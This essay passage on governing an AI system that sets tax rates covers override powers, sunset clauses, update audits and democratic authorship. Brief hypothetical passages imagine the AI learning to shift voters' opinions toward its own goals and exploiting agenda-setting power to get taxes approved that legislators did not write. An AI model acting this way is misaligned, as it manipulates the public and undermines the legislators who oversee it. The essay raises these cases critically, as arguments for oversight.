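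Congress can't simply extend the Fed's legal protection to an American board that used an AI policy designer to set binding tax rules, because such a board could hardly claim a historical precedent like the Fed's. The board would be exercising what the Supreme Court calls executive power, so the president could probably dismiss any member who refused to change the AI's objective. Congress could still make it harder for a president to take full control by requiring a quorum or a large majority before the board acted.

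Even the Fed's protection has turned out to be limited. The law has kept Cook in office for more than a year since Trump first tried to fire her, but a footnote in the ruling allowed him to try again if he gave her notice and an opportunity to respond. In October he set up a committee to investigate her, and The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* describes the order for a White House hearing as unprecedented. The committee's three members all hold posts in his administration. In November Cook refused to appear, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) reports that the committee had by then moved the hearing to 14 December.

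Some of the Fed's protection came from outside the courts. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Powell over the cost of renovating two Fed buildings. It dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee to succeed Powell, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). Powell has also apparently decided to stay on as an ordinary governor, which denies Trump another seat to fill.

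Trump's nominee, Kevin Warsh, became Fed chair in May 2026. ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026) reports that he said in July the Fed would remain independent and bring inflation down. In September the Fed raised interest rates, although Trump wanted them cut. By early December its main rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent and one report put inflation at 3.7 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026). Observers expected another rate rise within days.

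So the Fed was still acting independently at that point, with its chair raising rates against the wishes of the president who had picked him. This fits Tucker's account of officials who value their reputation, but doesn't prove it. Inflation was well above the 2 percent target, so almost any central banker might have done the same, and Warsh has only one vote on the committee that sets rates. One analyst thinks Trump blames the rest of the board for leaving Warsh little choice, which would explain the renewed effort to remove Cook.

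The Fed's public record has become less complete, however. Trump and Warsh have spoken several times since May, and earlier calls that Trump revealed don't appear in the Fed's published calendars, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026). Powell had disclosed several meetings with Trump and issued statements about what they discussed. Tucker's requirement of public reasons is less effective if a president can argue for a rate cut on an unrecorded call.

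Laws that restrict the removal of officials wouldn't insulate an AI policy designer, because a president who wanted a different tax schedule could change the system without removing it. He could have someone edit the objective, change an assumption in the simulator or run another search, and he would need the cooperation of only the few people with access. To insulate the system, a law would have to protect those people from dismissal and require a vote in parliament to change the objective. It should also require a public log of every change and search, which would be considerably easier to keep complete than a record of a president's phone calls to officials.

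## How can an economic rule be overridden, ended or amended once it is running?

If the imaginary parliament adopts a rule that lets the AI policy designer adjust tax rates every year without a vote, it needs ways to stop or change the rule or its results. An override sets aside one result and leaves the rule in force. A suspension stops the whole rule and puts an agreed fallback in its place. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless parliament renews it, and an amendment changes the rule itself.

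| Device | Example | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The AI raises the top rate to 43 percent, and the minister keeps it at 41 for a year | The finance minister, if parliament soon confirms it |
| Suspension with a fallback | Revenue collapses, and the last rates parliament voted for return | Parliament, or an audit office once a published condition is met |
| Sunset clause | The AI's authority to change rates ends after three years | Parliament |
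| Amendment | Inequality aversion in the objective goes from 1 to 1.4 | Parliament |

An override does not fix the cause of a bad result. The AI will probably choose 43 percent again next year because its objective and simulator have not changed. A minister who keeps overriding the same rate needs an amendment.

### The price of an override

Ministers who can easily override a rule will do so before elections, and people will stop relying on it. But a mistake in the simulator will affect everyone's tax bills for years if ministers can hardly ever override the rule.

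The economist Susanne Lohmann worked on this problem for central banks in 1992. She showed that a government can do better by appointing a strict central banker and keeping a power to overrule her, as long as using the power costs the government something. The inflation model from the previous section can illustrate this. Under Rogoff's strict banker people expect inflation of 0.8 percent. In an ordinary year the government could reduce its loss by 0.48 if it overruled her and chose inflation itself. In the year of the energy shock it could reduce its loss by 1.27. Whether it does so depends on what an override costs it in embarrassment, measured in the same units:

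| Cost of an override | Ordinary year | Energy shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Government overrides | Government overrides |
| 1 | Banker decides | Government overrides |
| 2 | Banker decides | Banker decides |

At a cost of 0.2 the government overrules the banker every year. People come to expect this, inflation returns to 2 percent, and appointing her achieved nothing. At a cost of 2 she has her way even when the government has a good reason to object. A cost of 1 keeps the override for emergencies. (These figures ignore the effect that an occasional override would have on what people expect.)

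In Lohmann's model, the banker can also anticipate an override. She gives way just enough to make it not worth the government's trouble, so the power to override changes policy without being used. An AI policy designer wouldn't give way unless someone had programmed it to predict what ministers will tolerate, and a parliament might not want that. An override that influences a central bank without being used may therefore have no effect on an AI.

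### Powers to direct a central bank

Four countries with independent central banks have written such a power into law. *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* (Morris, 2025) gives the terms for Australia, and statutes give them for the other three: the *Bank of Canada Act* (Government of Canada, 1985), the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* (New Zealand Government, 2021) and the UK's *Part II Monetary Policy* (UK Government, 1998).

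| Country | What the government can do | How long it lasts | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Decide the policy the bank must follow | No fixed term | Both houses get the order and statements from the government and the bank |
| Canada | Give the governor a written directive in specific terms | A period stated in the directive | The public at once, parliament within 15 sitting days |
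| New Zealand | Replace the bank's economic objective or add to it | Up to 12 months, renewable any number of times | The public and parliament, which can cancel the order |
| Britain | Direct monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances" | 28 days unless both houses approve, and never more than three months | Parliament |

No government appears to have used any of these powers. They could be too damaging to use, or the two sides may settle their differences first. Australia offers some evidence for the second explanation. Morris recounts that Paul Keating once got interest rates raised by threatening to use the power. In 1982 John Howard, then treasurer, wanted the central bank to release funds that commercial banks had to keep with it, so that they could lend more to home buyers. The outgoing governor warned him of a "civil war". Howard asked the next governor whether he was refusing,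 raised the possibility of an override, and got his way.

Morris thinks such threats encourage discussion and caution. But most of Australia's procedure is meant to make disagreements public, and ministers who get what they want through private threats never have to table anything or accept responsibility for the policy. An override should therefore require ministers to publish their requests as well as their orders.

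An independent review recommended in 2023 that Australia abolish the government's power to override the Reserve Bank. The reviewers argued that a future government might ignore the convention against using it. They also said that comparable countries have no such power, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. However, the laws of Canada, New Zealand and Britain all contain one. A government bill introduced in November 2023 would have removed the power, but the reforms that parliament passed a year later kept it, as InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reported. During the negotiations, the Greens called on the government to use the power immediately to cut interest rates, which is the kind of use the reviewers feared. The government refused.

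An override power can be too broad, as Britain's was. A 1946 law let the Treasury give the Bank of England any direction it thought necessary in the public interest, without having to tell parliament. During the financial crisis the chancellor, Alistair Darling, asked whether he could use this law to make the Bank lend more freely. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020) reports that he was told it might be legal. He decided that a public row with the Bank's governor would be disastrous at such a moment. The article notes that a broad power also exposes ministers to requests from every side. In 1953 a member of parliament wanted the Treasury to order the Bank to print new notes faster, so that the Queen's portrait would appear on them in time for her coronation.

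The British power of 1998 is the best model for an AI-set tax, because it ends by itself and parliament has to vote early. It needs one change, so that a minister who overrides the AI can only restore the rate that parliament last approved. If she could pick any rate, the override would let her tax without parliament, which is worse than the problem the override was meant to solve.

New Zealand's version of the override changes the objective instead of the result, which suits a central bank better than an AI. A committee told to put employment first for a year can think about what that means, but an AI given a new objective will run a new search and may return a schedule that nobody has examined.

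### Automatic cuts that politicians had to live with

Central bankers use judgement, so overriding them sets one person's judgement against another's. Some economic rules run on a formula instead, and these are closer to an AI-designed tax. Three of these formulas imposed cuts automatically, and politicians treated each one very differently.

Sweden's public pensions normally rise with average wages, minus 1.6 percentage points. Settergren (2021), who heads analysis at the Swedish Pensions Agency, describes a "final" stabiliser on top of this. Each year the agency calculates:

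balance ratio = assets / liabilities

The assets are mostly the estimated value of future contributions, plus a reserve fund. If the ratio falls below 1, the agency multiplies the yearly pension adjustment by that ratio, without a vote in parliament.

The reserve fund lost a lot of money in 2008, and the ratio set for 2010 implied a cut of about 3.3 percent. Before the cut took effect, parliament amended the formula to use a three-year average of the fund's value instead of its value on one day. This reduced the first cut to about 1.7 percent and pushed some of the loss into later years. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2009* gives the ratio for 2011 as 0.9549, which took another 4.5 percent off the adjustment. Because wages were also growing slowly, pensions fell in cash terms by 3.0 percent in 2010 and 4.3 percent in 2011.

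The cuts became an issue in Sweden's September 2010 election campaign, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2010* (2011). The government lowered pensioners' taxes to soften the cuts but let the formula run. The ratio for 2013 was 1.0198, which the agency said meant an extra increase of 1.98 percent.

Barr and Diamond's *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism* (2011) finds that the mechanism can impose large, sudden losses on retired people and tends to favour workers at their expense. Parliament later partly addressed the first problem by having each year's adjustment reflect only a third of the imbalance. So Sweden amended the rule a good deal but never overrode it. It probably helped that five parties had negotiated the pension reform together in the 1990s, since no large party could then blame it on its opponents.

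The US Congress created the Sustainable Growth Rate formula in 1997 to limit what Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. It set a spending target that grew roughly with the economy. If doctors' total billing went over the target, all doctors' fees went down the next year. A doctor who ordered fewer tests got the same cut as one who ordered more, so doctors had little reason to order fewer.

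The formula cut fees by about 5 percent in 2002. Doctors protested, and from 2003 Congress passed 17 short-term laws that set aside every later cut. These laws postponed the cuts without cancelling them or changing the formula, so the cuts piled up, even though the formula could subtract at most 7 percentage points in any one year. By 2012 the scheduled cut was 27.4 percent. No member of Congress would let that happen, but repeal had become expensive because official budget forecasts were based on the cuts taking place. Congress finally repealed the formula in April 2015, with a cut of 21 percent pending.

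The Medicare formula shows both ways an override can go wrong. Congress could set aside the formula's cuts so easily that doctors had no reason to expect them. Each short-term law that blocked the cuts also removed the urgency of fixing the formula, so the mistaken formula stayed in law for another 12 years.

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 applied the same idea to the whole federal budget. It set a falling limit for the deficit, from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If forecasts showed the deficit more than $10 billion over the limit, the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, calculated the across-the-board spending cuts that the president had to make.

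In *Bowsher v. Synar*, decided in July 1986, the Supreme Court struck down that step by seven votes to two. Working out the cuts meant carrying out the law, which is the president's job, so the Court held that it could not be left to the comptroller general, whom Congress could remove from office. The Act included a fallback for this case, under which the cuts would go to Congress for an ordinary vote. Congress used it within weeks to reaffirm $11.7 billion of cuts that were already in force. A law passed in 1987 gave the job of working out the cuts to the president's budget office and moved the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

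The Act did not balance the budget. The actual deficit was $221 billion in 1986 and $269 billion in 1991. Its trigger depended on a forecast made around the start of the year, so an optimistic forecast could avoid a cut, and nothing happened if the deficit then came in higher. Congress also moved a military payday by a few days to shift its cost into the previous year. In 1990, facing a cut of more than $80 billion, Congress replaced the deficit limits with spending limits.

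Both American formulas eventually required cuts too large for anyone to carry out, while Sweden's never required more than a few percent at a time. That is probably the most useful difference for anyone designing a tax, although three cases with different subjects can't prove it. *Bowsher* is also a legal warning for countries with a strict separation of powers. If an audit office can suspend an AI-designed tax, the law has to settle beforehand whether a body that answers to the legislature may do so, and what happens if a court rules that it may not.

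### Do sunset clauses produce a real review?

Britain put a sunset on its wartime income tax, which was due to end with the war against Napoleon. In 1816 the government asked to keep the tax at half the rate. After many petitions from around the country, the House of Commons refused by 238 votes to 201. Robert Peel brought the tax back for three years in 1842, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. It is still formally temporary and needs an act of Parliament every year, but nobody seriously expects it to lapse.

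American tax law has a similar record. In 2001 Congress passed income tax cuts that would expire at the end of 2010, largely because Senate rules made permanent cuts harder to pass. It later extended them for two years, then made most of them permanent in January 2013. Most of the 2017 cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025, but Congress made most of those permanent that July. The deadlines forced votes, but by then members were mainly voting on whether to raise their constituents' taxes. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that sunsets in the tax code also help politicians raise money, because every expiry date gives lobbyists a reason to come back.

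Sunset laws for government agencies have done somewhat better. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within a few years. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs after finding that the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Texas kept its law. It has a commission whose staff study each agency roughly every 12 years and publish a report before the legislature votes. By the commission's own count, the process has abolished more than 40 agencies.

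When a rule has an expiry date, the review beforehand matters more than the date itself. For an AI-designed income tax, parliament could require an independent office to publish a comparison of promised and actual results six months before the renewal vote. Parliament should also decide in advance what happens if the vote fails, because members will renew almost anything if the alternative is no income tax at all.

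### When does an update count as an amendment?

A tax rule learned by an AI can change while the text of the law stays the same, so there may be no amendment for people to read, as there is with an ordinary tax law. The ministry might retrain the AI on new data, correct an assumption in the simulator, or find that a supplier has replaced the language model that simulates taxpayers. Officials would call all of this maintenance, but some of it would amend the rule.

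Solowey (2019) argues in *Digital Delegation Doctrine* that a legislature could reduce, but not eliminate, officials' discretion by writing monetary policy as an algorithm. This works if the algorithm stays as the legislature wrote it. If officials decide when to retrain it and on what data, they regain that discretion in a form that is harder to notice.

Tax bills also change under fixed rules, so a change in the result doesn't prove that anyone has changed the policy. If the law ties the brackets to prices, parliament has already approved what happens when prices rise. To separate the two, the ministry can run the old and new versions on the same data:

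change in bill = (old version on new data − old version on old data) + (new version on new data − old version on new data)

Suppose the dentist paid £38,000 last year and owes £39,400 this year. The old version, run on this year's data, gives £38,600. So £600 of the increase comes from changes in her income and in prices, under a rule that parliament approved, and the other £800 comes from the update, which no one voted for.

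Parliament could treat an update as an amendment if the second part exceeds, say, £50 for any household in a published set of examples. The examples would need to include people whose bills an average would hide, such as carers and people with irregular work. This test can still miss differences, because two versions may produce identical bills today but quite different ones in a recession. The ministry should therefore also compare them in a few hypothetical economies, including weak ones.

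Regulators of other products already deal with this problem by approving some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-based medical devices submit a plan of expected changes. Changes within an approved plan need no new approval, while others may. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts high-risk systems from a fresh assessment when they change in ways the provider set out at the start. A parliament could authorise, for example, yearly updates to wage data but no change to assumptions about how people respond to tax. The list of permitted changes should be shorter for a tax than for a medical device, because taxpayers disagree more than patients do about what counts as an improvement.

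None of this works unless the ministry keeps an exact copy of each version, including its code, learned numbers, simulator and data. A court can also use that copy to see which rule produced a disputed bill. If the simulator uses a rented language model, the contract should give the ministry a copy of the model that it can keep running, because the supplier may withdraw it and nobody could then repeat the search. The public log of changes should also record what each update did to the example households, because readers can learn little from an entry such as "routine retraining, March".

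### A 40 percent rate with a two-point cap

Limiting how far an AI may move a rate looks like a simple alternative to this checking. Suppose parliament sets a tax rate at 40 percent, lets the AI move it by at most 2 points a year, and adds a sunset after three years. The second column shows how far the rate can move under these rules. The third adds a cumulative cap that keeps the rate within 3 points of the one parliament last voted for.

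| | Annual cap only | With a cumulative cap of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's vote | 40% | 40% |
| Year 1 | 42% | 42% |
| Year 2 | 44% | 43% |
| Year 3 | 46% | 43% |

If the annual cap is the only limit, the rate can rise from 40 to 46 percent over three years before anyone votes on it. Someone with £50,000 taxed at this rate would pay an extra £1,000 in the first year, £2,000 in the second and £3,000 in the third. Few parliaments would pass an increase that large without a long debate, but each annual step is legal and small enough to pass without much notice.

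By the time of the sunset vote, schools and hospitals will also depend on revenue from the 46 percent rate. Members who would never have raised the tax by 6 points will have to find the money to lower it again. If they renew the arrangement as it stands, the AI starts from 46 and can reach 52 in another three years. Renewal should therefore require parliament to vote on a specific rate, and the cumulative cap should count from the last rate parliament explicitly chose. Zhang and colleagues' limit on how far a new rule may depart from a starting rule raises the same problem. If the starting rule is always last year's, the rule can still drift far from the original, only more slowly.

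The law must also say which rate applies if parliament doesn't renew. If the last rate stays in force, the sunset ends the AI's authority but leaves its 46 percent rate in place indefinitely, which is nearly the opposite of what most people would expect. Going back to 40 percent is simpler, but it creates a budget shortfall overnight. A reasonable compromise would be to return to 40 percent over two years.

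A cap on rates also leaves total bills uncapped. With seven brackets, the AI could raise five rates by 2 points each and lower two, and a surgeon whose income runs through all seven would pay the combined change. Parliament could add a limit on how much any example household's bill may rise above what it would have been under the last schedule members voted for. But tight limits can block needed corrections. If the simulator was badly wrong about the 40 percent rate, a cap of 3 points may be too small to correct it, and parliament will have to amend the rate itself.

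### Triggers, and a fallback that still works

A review scheduled after three years may come too late if something goes wrong in the fourth month. A law can list events that force an early review, such as revenue more than 3 percent below the forecast, an unusual share of successful appeals, or a supplier replacing a model. The appeals trigger would have caught Robodebt, which the department continued even as it kept losing individual cases. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings suggests basing triggers on actual results, since a ministry that wants to avoid a review can produce a more optimistic forecast. An office outside the ministry should do the measuring.

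Serious triggers could automatically suspend the AI's tax rates and restore the last schedule parliament voted for. Such a provision is easy to write into law but may be hard to carry out. After six years of AI-set rates, the economists who used to prepare the tax schedule will have moved to other jobs. The old costing model may not run on current computers, and employers may need months of notice to update their payroll software.

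People lose skills they don't use, sometimes quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found growths called adenomas in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the AI arrived a few months earlier. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may explain the drop. In 2013, American aviation regulators advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because they had the same concern about lost skills.

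A finance ministry could do something similar. Once a year, a small team would calculate the budget and a sample of tax bills under the fallback schedule, without the AI, and publish how long it took and where it got stuck. The team would cost money every year, but nobody would use its results in a normal year, so it would be an obvious candidate for cuts. Parliament should protect the team's budget in the same law that gives the AI its authority, and make that authority lapse if the ministry skips the exercise.

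## Does handing rule design to AI weaken democratic authorship or strengthen it?

Citizens may feel that someone else wrote an AI-designed tax, even if parliament keeps the power to end it. Democratic authorship means that people can regard the rules they live under as their own making. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in 1762 that people who obey a law they have given themselves are free. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas later adapted the idea to modern states, where he thought people should be able to see themselves as having written the laws that bind them.

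A dentist who has never written a tax bill can reasonably see herself as an author of a tax if people could argue about it before it passed, if their representatives could have changed it, and if she understands the reasons for it well enough to defend or attack them. Democratic authorship can't mean that citizens draft the laws, since most members of parliament have never written a tax bill either.

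### Rule by algorithm

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* makes a well-known argument that algorithms weaken democratic authorship. An algocracy is a system of government in which computer programs organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. Danaher argues that a legitimate way of making decisions must let people participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

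He compares this to an Amazon warehouse. People used to shelve books with books, but Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, so workers can find it only by following the route the software gives them. The system is efficient and everyone knows its purpose, but nobody could run the warehouse without the software. A parliament could be in a similar position after ten years of taxes set by AI, if no member could say why the fourth bracket starts where it does or what moving it would do.

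Danaher argues that people must be able to examine and criticise the factors that produce a system's results, though they don't need to follow every calculation. Telling them that the system catches tax evaders or reduces poverty isn't enough. He expects such scrutiny to be difficult even without secrecy, because programmers build new programs on top of old ones until hardly anyone understands the whole. If a few programmers do understand it, they become the kind of ruling experts that Estlund objected to.

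*The Root of Algocratic Illegitimacy* argues that this is too simple, because opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to it. On that view, a ministry might solve some of the problem by giving the dentist a proper appeal, even if parts of the system stayed hard to understand. But appealing her own bill wouldn't give her a part in making the tax rules.

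Danaher himself doubts that governments should simply remove these systems. They can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and a carefully built one might be less biased than officials. Governments would have to weigh those benefits against the loss of participation.

### What the public can't tell the system

Weyl (2019), in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, objects to leaving most policy to experts trained in formal methods while the public judges only the final results. Weyl, an economist who has designed such methods himself, argues that every formal model leaves something out, and that the omissions tend to reflect the limited experience of the people who built it. Others often know what is missing, but they can respond only in forms the designers allow, such as votes and survey answers. Weyl points out that experts instead communicate with each other by writing papers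 and arguing in seminars.

Suppose a plasterer votes against a new tax because his customers pay him months late and the tax is due before their money arrives. The AI policy designer can learn from his vote that he dislikes the tax, but not why. If the ministry waits for the tax's results instead, it may learn about the problem only after plasterers have gone bankrupt.

Weyl supports his argument with disasters ranging from the planning of Brasília to the Soviet famine in Ukraine. These cases are weaker evidence than he suggests, because some of the governments also punished critics, which may have mattered more than any formal model. His case against auction designers is stronger, because their models often assume that bidders know exactly what an item is worth to them and don't care what their rivals win.

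He would keep technical design, but he wants designers to accept somewhat worse scores in return for systems that outsiders can understand, criticise and adapt. He calls this quality legibility and doubts that anyone can fully formalise it, so adding a complexity penalty to the AI's objective wouldn't satisfy him.

### A tax system that works as intended

Better models and clearer explanations would resolve some of these complaints. Mökander and Schroeder use their thought experiment to ask what would still be wrong if the technology worked. They suppose the country broadly agrees to reduce economic inequality and lets the AI pursue that goal by experimenting with taxes on the population. They raise three objections.

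One objection is that the system pursues equality at the expense of other values, such as freedom. Tasioulas (2022) complains more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* about the "optimizing mindset" of many computer scientists and economists, who focus on fulfilling as many preferences as possible. Parliament could add freedom to the objective, but it would then have to decide in advance how much freedom to trade for how much equality. Members of parliament now settle such conflicts case by case and sometimes change their minds.

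Mökander and Schroeder also object that the system overrides people's sense of what they owe each other. Citizens can see tax as a contribution to a shared life, whereas the AI treats taxpayers as a source of revenue. Suppose one group of high earners keeps working when taxes rise because they feel they owe it to poorer people, while another group cuts its hours. If their elasticities are 0.25 and 0.5, the Saez formula again gives top rates of 73 and 57 percent, so the AI would tax the first group more because of its sense of duty. Parliament can prevent this by requiring the same rates for everyone, but the formula gives no reason to do so.

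The remaining objection is that the AI could undermine self-determination, because it is supposed to serve goals that people have chosen but also learns how to change their behaviour and attitudes. It might discover that voters protest against one large tax rise but get used to five small ones. A later poll showing support for the tax would then partly reflect the AI's effect on their opinions. Mökander and Schroeder conclude that such a system would in effect help to choose its own goals.

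Ordinary tax systems shape attitudes too. Mökander and Schroeder cite research suggesting that people trust institutions and obey laws more readily where rules are clear and consistently applied, as in Sweden, than where exemptions make people suspect that others are getting a better deal, as in the United States. But a Swedish finance minister doesn't run continuous experiments on which sequence of tax rises people will tolerate. The objection is much stronger against this imagined system than against an AI that searches in a simulator and gives parliament a schedule to vote on.

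### If governments need people less

Mökander and Schroeder also describe how taxation helped citizens gain power. People who pay taxes are more likely to demand representation, and governments that need the money have a reason to listen. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made the related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover by AI.

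Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise most of its revenue from AI companies and run its offices with few civil servants. It would still hold elections, but it would have less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt. Companies that no longer needed many workers could also use their wealth to influence the government, so people who lost control over the economy would find it harder to keep control over politics.

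Parliament could hand control of tax rates to an AI in steps that each might look sensible. It could let the AI suggest rates because its suggestions are good, then let it set them because few members read the suggestions.

The history of oil wealth suggests that this predicted future isn't inevitable. Many governments that rely on oil revenue are undemocratic, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Changing who designs the tax schedule would address only a small part of the problem, because a government could write all its tax laws without AI and still stop depending on its citizens.

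### Learning what a principle costs

AI design may also help citizens take more control of their laws. Mökander and Schroeder think its main benefit to democracy is that people must state their goals precisely before the AI can search for rules, which exposes those goals to public debate. They quote the political scientist Sven Steinmo, who said that citizens want higher public spending and lower taxes. A politician can promise both, but a ministry that has to give the AI an objective and a budget must decide how much of one to give up for the other. Most people can join a debate about what taxes are for, even though few follow the details of tax policy.

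An AI can also search more widely than a team of experts who start from the current tax, and it can return more than one answer. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a system, tested with evidence from Thailand, that keeps competing goals separate and shows people the trade-offs so they can discuss them.

Suppose the AI finds a tax schedule that is worth £400 a year to the average household, measured by parliament's objective, but takes 70p of each extra pound from people on low wages. Many members think this is wrong whatever the total benefit. They ask for a second search in which no rate on incomes below £20,000 exceeds 50 percent, and the benefit falls to £370. Members can now decide whether the cap is worth about £30 a year to the average household. Economists could do the same calculation by hand, but members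 wouldn't ask many questions if each answer took a month.

This would strengthen authorship most if the opposition and outside groups, such as the carers' organisation, could order searches as well.

### People choose the goals and AI chooses the policies

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box". Given goals and constraints, the box produces better policies than human experts, although nobody can work out how. Sætra's argument for using it has three premises: the first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental values; the society should adopt the policies that best serve those values; and, in certain areas, AI is better than people at finding those policies. He accepts that the argument fails if AI never becomes good enough.

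He then considers five objections: that people need politics to flourish, that legitimacy requires participation, that machines can't be moral, that nobody can understand their reasons, and that nobody answers for their mistakes. He concludes that none of these defeats the argument, as long as people control the society's direction and fundamental goals and there are working controls and backups.

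Sætra's most relevant reply here is about participation. He argues that most citizens have little influence on policy now, and that a politics concerned only with fundamental values would be easier to understand and join. People would be equally free to debate the goals and equally excluded from writing the policies. But equal exclusion isn't worth much by itself, since a king's subjects can be equally excluded too. Sætra's case depends on whether debating the goals would give people enough control over the policies.

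He also thinks people should resist careless references to "democratic" AI, which can dilute the idea of democracy, according to a University of Oslo page on his work.

Kasy also focuses on objectives, but he wants to extend democratic control. He calls for public debate and binding collective decisions, at many levels of society, about what AI systems maximise. Kasy (2025) adds in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* that the important conflicts are between groups of people rather than between people and machines. In practice, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the objective.

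A parliament that votes on a formula may still not control the rules that result. If one company owns the only computers and simulator that can run the search, it can say that a proposed objective is too expensive to test, and members will have no way to check. Parliament would need its own access to these resources, or at least a second supplier.

### The Habermas Machine

Some researchers have used AI to help people write a shared position instead of finding a policy for them. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which they described in *Science* in October 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that might express common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The group then ranks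 the most promising drafts. Members criticise the winning draft, the machine revises it, and they vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In a comparison with human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average after the discussions. The researchers then found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to represent the British population.

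The human mediators were other participants, so the 56 percent doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. The machine also didn't check facts. But its statements reflected dissenting opinions as well as the majority's, and participants could object to a draft in their own words, which would have let the plasterer explain his problem.

Later research raises two doubts about using such a system for real decisions. In a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a public deliberation if AI would run parts of it, and expected the discussion to be worse. Such a consultation might therefore attract mainly people who already like AI. The same year, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, including some of the Habermas Machine's creators, showed that language models could be trained to stand in for individual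 participants in a search for consensus. This could make deliberation much cheaper, but citizens would have little reason to regard a statement as their own if their stand-ins had done all the discussing.

People can also agree on a statement without settling the policy. The dentist and the cleaner might both accept that taxes should ask more of people who can afford it while still rewarding work. That statement is compatible with a top tax rate of either 40 or 70 percent. An AI designing the policy would need a specific rate, and the two would probably disagree again once someone proposed one.

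### Can people choose goals before they see the policies?

Sætra's proposal works best if people can settle their goals before considering policies. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials usually can't do this. People don't know in general how much unemployment they would accept to reduce inflation, because that depends on the circumstances. They discover what they value by choosing between actual policies that combine several goals in different ways.

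The members who rejected the 70 percent rate on low wages had approved an objective that mentioned only incomes. They learned from the result that they also cared about how much of each extra pound people keep. They hadn't been careless, since hardly anyone could list every unfair feature a tax might have before seeing it.

So having to state goals in advance strengthens democratic authorship only if parliament treats its first statement as a draft. Parliament can run a search, look at the resulting tax, revise the objective and search again. In Mökander and Schroeder's thought experiment, people would discover such problems only by living with them. If the AI's defenders accept this kind of revision, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But citizens would then have to consider tax rates as well as fundamental values, so politics would be less simple than Sætra proposes.

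### Is approving a rule the same as writing it?

Parliaments already pass many rules that others have written. Specialist lawyers draft British government bills, and the US Congress has often voted on trade agreements under procedures that forbid amendments. A 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that, over eight years, American state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from texts by companies and campaign groups, and that more than 2,100 of them became law.

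Defenders of AI design can fairly say that politicians already rely on others to write some laws. But the copied bills angered people because they thought a vote didn't make a lobbyist's text the public's law. Legal drafters are a better comparison. They normally work from instructions about what the law should do, and a minister can ask them why they wrote a clause, whereas an AI policy designer decides the policy itself by choosing the rates.

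The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much power lies in writing a proposal that others can only accept or reject. Suppose the current tax rate is 30 percent and the median member of parliament wants 40. If she likes a rate less the further it is from 40, she will accept anything between 30 and 50. A ministry that wants more revenue can then propose 49 percent and win, because she and the members who want a higher rate than she does form a majority, and they all prefer 49 to 30. If members could amend the proposal freely, they would choose 40. The result is worse for the median member if rejection would end the tax. She would then accept any rate below 80 percent, because even 79 is closer to 40 than zero is.

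An AI told to find the highest-scoring tax that can pass would learn to exploit this, and members would approve a tax they had little part in writing.

Legislators would need to be able to amend the optimised tax schedule, which is awkward because changing one rate affects revenue and every other part of the calculation. When a member asks for a different rate, the ministry should fix that rate, let the AI search for the best values of the other six, and publish the new schedule with its score, rather than say that any amendment would ruin the result. A member who wants a 50 percent top rate would then have a complete alternative to defend, which she probably couldn't have produced without AI.

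Even a right to make changes may go unused. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites a Polish system that recommended how to allocate resources to help people find work. Clerks were supposed to review its recommendations but questioned fewer than 1 percent of them. Poland has since abandoned the system. Members of parliament have more time and authority than clerks, but they too may approve whatever they are given if checking it takes effort. Approving an AI-designed rule comes close to writing it only when members can get a different version and understand the rule well enough to know whether they want one.

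### Measuring control

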